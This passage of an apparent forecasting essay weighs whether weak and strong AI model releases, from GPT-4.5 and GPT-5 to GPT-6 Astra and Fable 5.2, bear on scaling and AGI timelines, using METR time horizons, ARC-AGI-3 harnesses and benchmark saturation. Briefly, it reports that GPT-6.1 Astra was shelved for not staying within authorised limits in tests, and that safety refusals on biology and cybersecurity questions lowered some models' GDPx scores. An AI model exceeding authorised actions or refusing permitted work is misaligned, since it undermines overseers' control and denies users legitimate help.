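In November 2024, Bloomberg reported (in an article republished by TechCentral) that OpenAI's Orion model had missed the company's target after a first round of training finished in September. Orion did poorly on coding questions unlike those in its training data, partly because OpenAI had too little code to train it on. Bloomberg's sources also said that Google's next Gemini model was below internal expectations, and that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Opus beat its predecessor by less than its size and cost seemed to justify. In December, Seetharaman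 (2024) reported in *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive* that OpenAI had carried out several large training runs for the project, at about half a billion dollars each.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told Bloomberg that "the AGI bubble is bursting a little bit". Ilya Sutskever told Reuters that the results of scaling up pretraining had plateaued, while Altman posted "There is no wall". Both could be right, because Sutskever was talking about pretraining and Altman about progress as a whole. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, argued at the time that pretraining was slowing but that other kinds of scaling would keep overall progress going.

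When OpenAI released the model, Altman warned that it "won't crush benchmarks". The scores in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) show what he meant:

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 38.2% | 62.5% | 15% |
| GPQA (science) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 30.7% | 38.0% | 61.0% |
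| SWE-Lancer Diamond (coding) | 23.3% | 32.6% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test, including both coding tests, but o3-mini, a small model trained to reason, scored far higher than GPT-4.5 in mathematics. METR tested an earlier version of GPT-4.5 and estimated its time horizon at about 30 minutes, with results between those of GPT-4o and o1. OpenAI (2025) wrote in the system card, a document on the model's training and safety tests, that GPT-4.5 was "not a frontier model", but deleted that line within hours.

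Marcus called GPT-4.5 "a nothing burger". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that it was "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm". According to The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"*, Chen argued that OpenAI uses its earlier models to project what the next order of magnitude should bring, and that GPT-4.5 matched the projection.

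Scaling laws partly support Chen. GPT-4.5 used about ten times as much pretraining compute as GPT-4, so there was no reason to expect a gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, a tenfold increase in compute eliminates about a third of the reducible loss, compared with more than half for a hundredfold increase.

Outsiders can't check OpenAI's projections, so tmychow, in *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, used Meta's Llama 3 models to estimate how benchmark scores change with compute. Meta had released eight text-only Llama 3 models within eight months, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Its methods probably changed little in that time, so differences between the models should mostly reflect compute. When tmychow extended the trend to ten times GPT-4's compute, GPT-4.5 matched or exceeded the predicted scores.

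This test is fairly easy to pass, however, because it leaves out how much OpenAI's methods improved in the two years between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5. If algorithms become about three times more efficient each year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate, two years of progress would be worth a ninefold increase in compute. Combined with the tenfold increase in actual compute, that is close to a full GPT generation. So GPT-4.5 may have been on trend for its compute but below trend once better algorithms are included.

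It was also a commercial disappointment. OpenAI charged 15 to 30 times as much for it as for GPT-4o. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought it was worse at coding than Anthropic's smaller Claude 3.6 Sonnet, and that this was "a big disaster" from OpenAI's point of view.

Later evidence complicates both Marcus's verdict and Chen's. Zvi points out that in the pretraining losses OpenAI published in November 2026, GPT-4.5's loss was close to that of GPT-5.5, a much later model. By that measure GPT-4.5 was a strong base model that lacked the reasoning training later models received, so "nothing burger" was too harsh. But it still did worse than o3-mini at mathematics, so more pretraining alone was a poor way to improve that ability. This is evidence against the view that bigger pretraining runs will soon produce AGI by themselves. It is only weak evidence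 against the view that scale plus research will, since reasoning training came from research.

### GPT-5

People expected a lot from GPT-5 largely because of its name, since each earlier whole-numbered GPT model had used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before. Some people had expected GPT-5 as early as November 2023. In February 2025, Altman described a more modest plan, in which GPT-5 would combine the quick answers of the GPT series with the step-by-step logic of the reasoning models.

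OpenAI released GPT-5 as a set of models with a router, a program that chose which model should answer each question. According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, the router failed at launch. OpenAI had also removed its older models from ChatGPT without notice and had to restore them for paying users. Some of the bad first impressions were therefore about the product rather than the best model in it.

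The models did better than OpenAI's earlier ones on most of the benchmarks it reported. GPT-5 scored 96.7% on a test of using software tools for telecoms customer service, and OpenAI noted that the test was only two months old. But people who tested models in their own fields were less impressed. Wildeford, in *GPT-5*, summed up their reaction as "meh". Daniel Litt, a mathematician, noticed no improvement in mathematics, and the forecaster Jesse Richardson didn't find the model good at predicting elections.

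When many commentators concluded that AI progress was stalling, Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* called this a case of "expectations shaping reality". GPT-3.5 had been useful for little beyond showing what might be possible, while companies quickly built GPT-4 into their products. A later improvement of the same size could easily feel smaller because people already had a useful model.

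METR's time horizons support this reply. Epoch AI calculated that GPT-5's horizon was 25 times as long as GPT-4's, which was 36 times as long as GPT-3's. GPT-5 came 29 months after GPT-4, which came about 33 months after GPT-3, so the horizon doubled roughly every six months in both periods. METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which covers that summer, says recent progress on autonomous tasks may have been faster than the long-term trend. These figures are mostly about software tasks, so they can't show that Litt or Richardson was wrong about mathematics or elections.

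In September 2025, Epoch AI undercut the argument about scaling when it concluded, in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*, that GPT-5's final training run had probably used less compute than GPT-4.5's. According to Transformer, continuing the old scaling pattern would have taken about 10^27 operations for pretraining alone.

Epoch AI's explanation is that reasoning training had become a much better use of money. Until 2024, developers typically spent about a hundred times more compute on pretraining than on post-training. The new techniques let them reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. For example, a model that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training might now need only $20 million of pretraining and the same amount of post-training. OpenAI could have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5,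 but that would have required more experiments, data and time, and competitors were catching up.

These are outside estimates of the final training run only. OpenAI's total spending on research compute, including experiments, probably rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Still, a model that used less training compute than its predecessor is a poor test of whether more training compute works, so GPT-5 is little reason to become more sceptical about scaling.

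They shouldn't necessarily undo all of it. OpenAI chose to scale post-training because the returns were better, which is some evidence that the returns to pretraining had become less attractive, at least at 2025 prices. Epoch AI expected this choice to be temporary, because post-training compute was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the total cost. It predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

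GPT-5 was also less unusual than it seemed. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the best models used less than three times its training compute. Progress in that period is therefore weak evidence of what a hundredfold increase would do.

### Which predecessor to compare with

The disagreement about GPT-5 was partly about which earlier model to compare it with. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on Epoch AI's capabilities index (ECI). Each annual rate below is GPT-5's lead over an earlier model divided by the time between the two releases.

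| Earlier model | ECI score | Time before GPT-5 | GPT-5's lead | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 125.8 | 29 months | 24.2 | about 10 |
| GPT-4o | 128.8 | 15 months | 21.2 | about 17 |
| o3 | 147.1 | 4 months | 2.9 | about 9 |

Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice the earlier pace. GPT-5 can therefore seem ahead of the trend when compared with GPT-4o but well behind it when compared with o3.

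Each comparison has a weakness. GPT-4o was only 3 points better than GPT-4 after 14 months, so starting from GPT-4o leaves out a slow period and makes GPT-5 look better. Starting from GPT-4 includes 13 months before progress accelerated. If the pace was about 8 points a year in those months and 15 afterwards, the average over the whole period would be about 12, and GPT-5's pace of 10 looks only slightly weak by comparison.

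The comparison with o3 is the least reliable because it covers such a short time. Epoch AI's scores are uncertain by several points. The uncertainty interval for Gemini 3 Pro's score, for example, is 151.5 to 158.4. If GPT-5's lead over o3 were only 2 points larger, the rate of improvement would rise from about 9 points a year to about 16, and GPT-5 would be on trend.

The choice of predecessor also helps explain why experts and ordinary users disagreed. Wildeford's subtitle called GPT-5 a small step for intelligence but "a giant leap for normal people". Hardly anyone outside the field had been using the reasoning models, so most people moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5, which scored about 21 points higher. Experts had already spent months with o3, and GPT-5 scored only about 3 points higher than that.

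A better way to judge whether progress has slowed is to compare the best models from any company at two widely separated dates. A single release can then look weak without affecting the trend much. Gemini 3 Pro, released about three months after GPT-5, scored 154.0, a rise of 4 points, or about 14 a year. That rate is as uncertain as any other measured over three months, but it doesn't support the idea that progress had stopped in August.

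### Why a model might be weak

When a model disappoints, forecasters need to know why. There are at least six possible reasons, and each should leave different evidence.

| Possible reason | What would point to it |
|---|---|
| Less compute than people assumed | The developer reveals a small training run, and later models with far more compute return to the trend |
| A failed training run | The loss ends up above the developer's own forecast, and a second run with the same data and budget reaches it |
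| Poor or scarce data | The model is weak mainly where its data was thin, and better data fixes this without a larger model |
| Weak post-training | More post-training of the same base model brings a large gain |
| Cost-cutting | A larger or slower version of the model does much better |
| A real limit to scaling | Fixing all of these problems brings little improvement, and other laboratories' larger models stall too |

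For GPT-5, the first explanation has the most support. Cost-cutting may also have contributed, but Epoch AI was unsure how much. Epoch AI pointed out that OpenAI could have trained a large model and then distilled it, which means training a smaller model to imitate it, if it had mainly wanted a cheap model.

Orion is harder to explain because it did use more compute, so a small training run can't be the reason it disappointed. There is some evidence of trouble during training. A Wall Street Journal report excerpted by OODA Loop described at least two large runs, with new problems each time. Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said in remarks quoted in *GPT 4.5* that OpenAI had to train the model across several clusters because one couldn't provide enough compute. But Chen said that stopping a run, studying it and restarting was normal and that OpenAI had done the same with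 GPT-4. A restarted run could still have reached the expected loss.

The data explanation fits the leaked complaints about coding. OpenAI's researchers blamed a shortage of good text, and the company trained Orion partly on material generated by GPT-4 and o1, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4*. One employee worried that this would make Orion resemble those older models.

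Even if a shortage of good data held Orion back, the problem is temporary only if developers can collect or generate more. Otherwise, the shortage is a real limit. Whether later models overcame it therefore matters more than whether Orion suffered from it. OpenAI's pretraining losses started falling again with GPT-5.3, though better methods could account for some of that fall.

Weak post-training now looks like the best explanation for much of GPT-4.5's poor performance, given how low its loss was. The cleanest test would be to give GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training as a later model and evaluate it again, but OpenAI has never published such a result.

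Outsiders usually have to wait for this evidence. Epoch AI estimated GPT-5's compute seven weeks after the release, when many people had already drawn conclusions from the model. OpenAI published GPT-4.5's loss 21 months after releasing the model. In the first days after a release, a forecaster can rarely rule out more than one or two of the six explanations and should change a forecast only modestly.

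### Models that never come out

Sometimes a lab disappoints by not releasing an expected model. In late September 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after the report. According to TecAdmin (2026), OpenAI claims that the model scores 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on GDPval v2, a test of professional work, while writing 22% less output. OpenAI also rates it at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest risk level in the company's safety framework. These are OpenAI's own results, but they make it hard to argue that GPT-6.1 Astra was missing because progress had stalled, as someone who tracked only public releases might have concluded from the gap.

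They also don't show that GPT-6.1 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.1 Astra has no public scores, so it should count as neither a success nor a failure.

A delay is evidence against scaling only if developers are more likely to delay weak models than strong ones, so the reason for the delay matters. Weak models are probably more likely to be delayed for commercial reasons. In 2024, Anthropic removed the words "coming soon" for Claude 3.5 Opus from its website, and people familiar with the project said the model had improved too little to justify its cost. That was modest evidence of diminishing returns. Safety concerns may instead delay strong models more, because developers have more reason to hold back a model that can break into computer systems. If safety delays become common, public releases will make progress look slower than it is.

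A company could also cite safety to hide that a model is weak. Outside testing of the shelved model would show whether it was. Without such testing, the company's next release is the best evidence. If a company shelved several models, citing safety, and then released one no better than its previous release, its explanation would start to look doubtful.

Developers can also hide a failure by changing a model's name. If the former employees are right about Orion, OpenAI meant it to be GPT-5, found it disappointing, and released it as GPT-4.5, a name that set lower expectations. Counting successful numbered generations is therefore a poor way to test scaling, because the company chooses the number after seeing the results.

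### Failures that would count heavily against scaling

The reports of late 2024 came closest to a pattern that would count against short AGI timelines, because three laboratories seemed to have the same problem at once. But the reports relied on anonymous sources, none of the companies had published its training compute, and all three might have been short of the same kind of data. By Epoch AI's measure, the best models were also improving unusually fast at the time, largely because of reasoning training.

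A stronger case would need several laboratories to train models with at least ten times the compute of their predecessors, and preferably a hundred times. They would have to publish the compute and the loss, so that nobody could attribute the result to a small or failed run. They would also have to give the models the best available post-training and plenty of time to reason. If those models still improved far less than earlier ones had for the same increase in compute, and a second round with different data did no better, bad luck would no longer be a reasonable explanation.

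The models' losses would show whether more compute had stopped improving prediction or better prediction had stopped producing new abilities. Either result would weaken the case for AGI within years, but the second problem would be harder to overcome, because a new source of data or a more efficient training method would only improve prediction further.

No model so far fits this description, though GPT-4.5 and Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth come closest. Epoch AI notes that Behemoth used more than three times GPT-4's training compute but didn't clearly beat the best models from other labs. Both models are evidence against the idea that the largest training run automatically produces the best model, but they don't show what would have happened if the same developers had also had the best data and post-training.

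The strongest evidence against the view that scaling leads to AGI might come from models that delight investors and customers. Suppose that three generations of models, each with ten times the compute of the last, set records on every benchmark but got no better at learning an unfamiliar job from a few weeks of experience. Critics of that view would then have much better evidence than they got from GPT-4.5 or GPT-5.

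## What strong models have shown

Two 2026 models encouraged people who expect AGI soon about as much as GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 had encouraged the critics. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached the top of METR's time-horizon chart in May. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra nearly completed ARC-AGI-3 in September, less than six months after the best model scored almost nothing on it. Both were large improvements, but each model did too well for its test to measure it properly.

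### Claude Mythos Preview

METR estimated the 50% time horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at at least 16 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists the earlier points on METR's chart as 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

METR could only say "or more" because it had too few hard tasks. To find a model's horizon, it gives the model tasks of many lengths and fits a curve to the success rate, which falls as the tasks get longer. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR can locate that point well only if the model fails many of the longer tasks, and the hardest ones in its suite took people about 30 hours. It therefore considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable.

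The problem already affected Opus 4.6, whose confidence interval ran from 5 hours to 66. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to about 8 or 20 hours. The rise from 12 hours to at least 16 was therefore much smaller than the uncertainty, and is weak evidence about whether progress was speeding up.

Longer tasks would help, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task costs at least $8,000. Few experienced programmers would leave their jobs for weeks to do it.

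Mythos looked less dramatic on the ECI, a broader measure, where Marcus notes in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that it was not far off the existing trend. The two measures are fairly consistent, however. According to Naam, each doubling of the 80% time horizon has come with a gain of about five ECI points. Epoch AI puts recent growth at about 15 points a year, which would mean three doublings a year, or one every four months, and METR's chart shows the same recent pace. So Mythos looks like a continuation of a fast trend, and much of the alarm was about how far the trend had already gone.

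### Criticisms of the time horizon

Marcus objects most to the 50% success rate, because he thinks the main problem with language models is reliability. METR also publishes a horizon for 80% success, which Naam gives as about 4 hours for Mythos Preview, at most a quarter of the 50% figure. The 80% horizon should be easier to measure, since METR's suite still has tasks well over 4 hours long.

Marcus is right that nobody has comparable figures for 95% or 99% success rates. But the 80% horizon was only a few seconds in early 2020, so models have become more reliable on tasks of a given length. Whether a 50% success rate is useful depends on how easily someone can check the work. It is more useful to a programmer who can run tests and throw away the failures than to a company that sends the output straight to its customers.

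He also objects that the tasks are all about software. A 16-hour horizon doesn't mean Mythos can do most things a person can do in 16 hours, and he doubts it could watch a new two-hour film and discuss the plot sensibly. This is a good reason not to use the chart to predict when AGI will arrive.

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace knowledge workers. A computer can score every task, none involve other people, and few are ruined by a single mistake. METR itself rated its tasks for "messiness", and no model in its original study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the main result. However, METR did that study about a year before it tested Mythos, so the 30% figure can't show how a 2026 model would do.

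He also criticises the human completion times. METR recruited most of its testers through its employees' professional contacts, had about three successful attempts per task, and paid by the hour, which rewarded slowness. But it also paid bonuses for finishing quickly, so it isn't clear which way the payments biased the results.

If METR overestimated how long every task takes people by the same factor, its time horizons would all be too long, but their doubling time would be unchanged. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with more realistic uncertainty about the human times. The horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%. METR may also have given the harder tasks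 to better engineers, a possible bias that remains untested.

Finally, Witkin argues that models may have memorised some answers. Of the 35 groups of tasks he could check in METR's largest set, 11 had public solutions. Memorisation could easily make a model's score too high. It is a less convincing explanation for the steady rise, because older models could have trained on many of the same solutions, although larger models do memorise more.

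Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a different problem, which is that tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take 2 minutes, across 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Beyond 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Models had passed the easier range by the end of 2024, when o1 reached 40 minutes, so the chart, if anything, understates progress since then compared with earlier progress.

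### GPT-6 Astra and the two harnesses

In each ARC-AGI-3 game, the model sees a grid of coloured cells and a list of allowed actions, but no rules and no goal. It has to work out both by playing. Its score depends on how many levels it completes and how many actions it needs compared with people. A score of 100% means it completed every level at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

People can solve all the games, but an ordinary player would not score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

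When the ARC Prize foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best score was about 0.5%. The next models did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. In July, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. On 3 September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

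The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, it keeps only the notes it writes. OpenAI complained in July that the harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Provider Adapter also keeps reasoning and summarises old material.

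ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with the memory features its developer designed. Both approaches are reasonable. Human players remember their own reasoning, so deleting a model's reasoning puts it at a disadvantage. But a generally intelligent system should be able to take good notes, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage the games with the Standard harness.

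ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning Astra did before it acted:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* concludes that the harness mattered more than the reasoning. But the Provider Adapter may have made the games too easy to show what reasoning adds. With the Standard harness, more reasoning generally helped, although Astra did better with none than with a little.

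TNW admits that it and other outlets compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The fair comparison uses Astra's 62.7% on that same harness, which is still a huge improvement over Sol's score in about two months.

Other developers got high scores from older models by changing only the harness. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had the models write each game's rules as a program, test it against what happened, and use it to plan. They report 99% with Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Strands Agents, which makes software for running AI agents, claims 99.95% with Opus 5. These results are self-reported, and Zeng and colleagues used the public games, which anyone can practise on. If the results are even roughly right, the models of July, given a good method, could already do much of what Astra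 did.

Astra needed less help. It turned the games into compact symbolic rules, and ARC Prize found that it had invented its own shorthand for tracking objects and planning moves. With the Provider Adapter, it used fewer actions than the typical successful human player on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than models even after models learned to finish the games.

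*'Welcome to the AGI era'* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman closed the launch briefing with those words, but ARC Prize declined to call the result AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games cover a small part of that ability. They have fixed rules and clear goals, and the same action always has the same effect. ARC Prize had said when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after seeing the result.

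ARC Prize builds its tests from tasks that are easy for people but hard for AI. A very low score on such a test is good evidence that a system isn't AGI, but a high score rules out only one of its possible weaknesses.

### How tests run out

Scores also rose sharply on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of Epoch AI's mathematics test. The best model scored about 5% when Epoch AI released the tier in July 2025. In *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI claims a score of 98%, or all but one of the 43 problems in the current version. Astra later solved the last one, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI had corrected many faulty problems between the two results, but the corrections can explain at most part of such a large rise.

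On most tests, saturation means scores bunch up below a ceiling. Lee gives the example of MMLU, a general knowledge test on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020. About 6.5% of its questions contain errors, so an honest score can't go much above 93%, and since 2024 the leading models have all scored between 88% and 93%. METR's chart has no ceiling, but when a model succeeds at the longest tasks, its estimated horizon becomes extremely uncertain.

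The next model would score nearly 100% on FrontierMath Tier 4 whether it were slightly better than Astra or far better. The likelihood ratio between those two possibilities is about one, so the score would give a forecaster no reason to favor either.

Tests tend to saturate when strong models appear, because a model looks like a breakthrough partly by solving problems that people chose for being too hard for earlier models. Models saturated FrontierMath Tier 4 in 14 months. They saturated ARC-AGI-3 in less than six months with the Provider Adapter, though scores with the Standard harness still distinguish between models.

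Harder tests restore the differences but make it difficult to compare new scores with old ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that combines several tests into an "Intelligence Index", gave Astra 61 at its launch, the same as the model it replaced and five points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.1, according to TNW. On a later version of the index, which used different tests, Astra led Fable 5.1 by eight points, 57 to 49, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). Someone who looked only at this index at launch could have called Astra a disappointment.

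OpenAI also changed five figures in its announcement on or after launch day. According to TNW, Fortune found that Astra's reported hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back, while Fable 5.1's listed mathematics score went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI said a few percentage points of noise are normal, which is a good reason to ignore small gaps between rivals' scores.

### The models that followed Astra

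Competitors caught up with Astra on many tests within about two months. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives these scores:

| Test | Fable 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE v2 (coding) | 56.3% | 65.5% | 61.2% | 69.9% |
| AutomationBench (business workflows) | – | 41.4% | 53.9% | 51.4% |
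| RoboDojo (controlling a simulated robot) | 27.6% | 29.8% | – | 64.9% |

Fable 5.2 also scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, according to PYMNTS, while Gemini 4 Carbon had scored 59. Astra's result was therefore not a fluke from one laboratory. Most later gains were modest, but the robot control score more than doubled.

GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's follow-up to GPT-6 Astra, improved more in cost than in ability. OpenAI says it scored 5.2 points more than its predecessor on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI also claims a 5.5-point lead over Fable 5.2, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that the two scores don't cover the same set of tasks. OpenAI's model attempted all 122, while the leaderboard counted only 113 for Fable because a substitute model had handled the other nine.

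Everyday tasks are also often too easy to show the difference between strong models. Zvi thinks in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that for most purposes Fable 5.2 is not appreciably better than Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5.5, and that the difference appears on hard, long or complex tasks. SemiAnalysis makes a similar point about social media, where many users prefer Google's Gemini 4 Neon to GPT-6.2 Astra. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that most of those users don't give the models hard enough problems to tell them apart. If so, first impressions will become a worse guide to progress as models improve.

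Ethan Mollick tried harder problems. He asked Fable 5.2 to turn a tiny keyboard with light-up keys into a game console. There were no public instructions that he knew of, so the model read the code of the apps that control the keyboard. Its six games worked the first time. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post in his newsletter One Useful Thing, he calls the model "almost" AGI. He defines AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, which leaves out most actual jobs. Even by that standard, he found that the model falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

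### Work without an answer key

GDPx, which SemiAnalysis released on 1 November, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. Opus 5.5 had the best score that day, at 12%. By 26 November, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3%, Fable 5.2 16.4% and Gemini 4 Carbon 10.9%. Carbon had scored 99.1% on ARC-AGI-3 with the adapted harness, so its near-perfect play in unfamiliar games did not carry over to GDPx's tasks.

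The low scores need careful interpretation because SemiAnalysis chose very difficult tasks, and no single person could do well in all 11 fields. Some models also refuse to answer questions about biology or cybersecurity for safety reasons, which lowers their overall scores. Kan and colleagues suspect that Neon came first in biology only because its rivals refused more often. They also found that GPT-6.2 Astra was bad at software engineering despite having the best overall score, so a strong average doesn't mean a model is strong in every field.

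OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46% of its own two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. The rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that the agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and that work that looks finished can contain serious mistakes.

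Naam calculates that models complete 80% of tasks about 16 minutes long at OpenAI, after adjusting for unclear instructions and broken tools, and about 9 minutes long at Google. On METR's tasks, Mythos Preview achieved the same success rate at 4 hours, which is 15 to 27 times as long. Part of the gap arises because METR measures task length by timing generally skilled programmers, while an expert in the particular field might be up to ten times faster. The rest is probably because real work is messier.

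The gap looks smaller at a 50% success rate, since OpenAI's agents complete nearly half of its two-to-four-hour tasks. Their success rate declines slowly as tasks get longer but varies greatly with the kind of work, so a single time horizon describes real research less well than it describes METR's tests.

Research also requires deciding what is worth doing and whether the result is any good. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 on questions from two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had a similar outcome. Two papers are a small sample, both models are older than Astra, and those authors may have judged the agents' work against the answers they had already reached.

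METR found a similar weakness when it added longer and more open-ended tasks to its suite in November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Progress on some tasks was still exponential. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. How bad the evaluation-design result is depends on how often the same staff would accept a human researcher's proposal.

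### Which sceptical predictions failed

Strong models have counted most against the idea that AI progress was about to stop. In the forecaster's example, the probability that returns to scaling were nearly exhausted fell from 20% to 5% after an above-trend model. Mythos and Astra, together with the strong models other companies released soon afterward, are at least as strong evidence against a general standstill, whatever caused the gains.

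Bouchard's prediction about unfamiliar video games has failed too, and so has ARC Prize's expectation that people would stay more efficient. A forum member suggested to Bouchard that a score of 40% on FrontierMath would be a sign of original mathematics. Astra scored more than twice that, but Bouchard had already rejected that test, so the score doesn't refute her by her own standard.

Marcus's argument about weak generalisation has been weakened but not refuted. Astra made few mistakes in unfamiliar games, and it wrote the rules it used instead of getting them from a programmer. Reliability is still poor elsewhere. According to Tom's Hardware, the best score on an Artificial Analysis test of knowledge and hallucination was only 54, on a scale from -100 to +100. Marcus also predicted that Mythos would complete under 20% of the freelance jobs in the Remote Labor Index. This forecast is better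 than most because it includes a specific number.

LeCun's doubts about language models in the physical world look weaker than they did. On RoboDojo, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9% with a simulated robot, beating most of the systems built specifically to control robots. That is still far from reliable planning in the real world.

One sceptic promised to take short timelines seriously if models reached a time horizon of 8 to 16 hours on realistic software tasks. Mythos reached that horizon on METR's tasks, but agents at OpenAI complete only 35% of real research tasks that take 4 to 8 hours. On that evidence, models have not yet met the sceptic's condition.

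The objection about learning has held up best. Astra learned each game quickly, but it used notes and stored reasoning, and playing did not change its weights. These results don't show that a model can spend a month in a job and become permanently better at it. They are also consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's position, because the two had expected models to saturate tests like these.

### Success that would bear on general intelligence

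If a model learned an unfamiliar job as quickly as a person does and remembered what it learned, that would be more informative than another record score. The model would have to do this in several fields, including some where no computer can check the answer. A high average across fields would not be enough, because excellent results in chip design can hide very poor ones in legal work.

The developer would also have to choose the harness beforehand and use the same one for every job. If engineers write new software for each job, a success may reflect their ability to generalise rather than the model's. Zeng and colleagues' harness shows how much a clever method can add.

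People who need the work should judge it without knowing whether a person or a model did it. METR's task of designing evaluations comes close to this. If METR's staff started using a model's designs about as often as human researchers' designs, that would be better evidence of general ability than a perfect score on another set of games. The evidence would be stronger still if researchers accepted agents' answers to the research questions in their own unpublished papers.

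Some of these tests will take a long time. Mollick told Fable 5.2 to launch a business that would earn him at least $20,000 in a year while taking no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. The model considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment salespeople which parks and water projects cities plan to fund. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to write the first issues. Only paying customers can show whether the idea was good, and one profitable newsletter could be luck. Comparing a hundred such businesses with a hundred run by people on the same budget would provide much stronger evidence.

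## Whether scaling is what produces the gains

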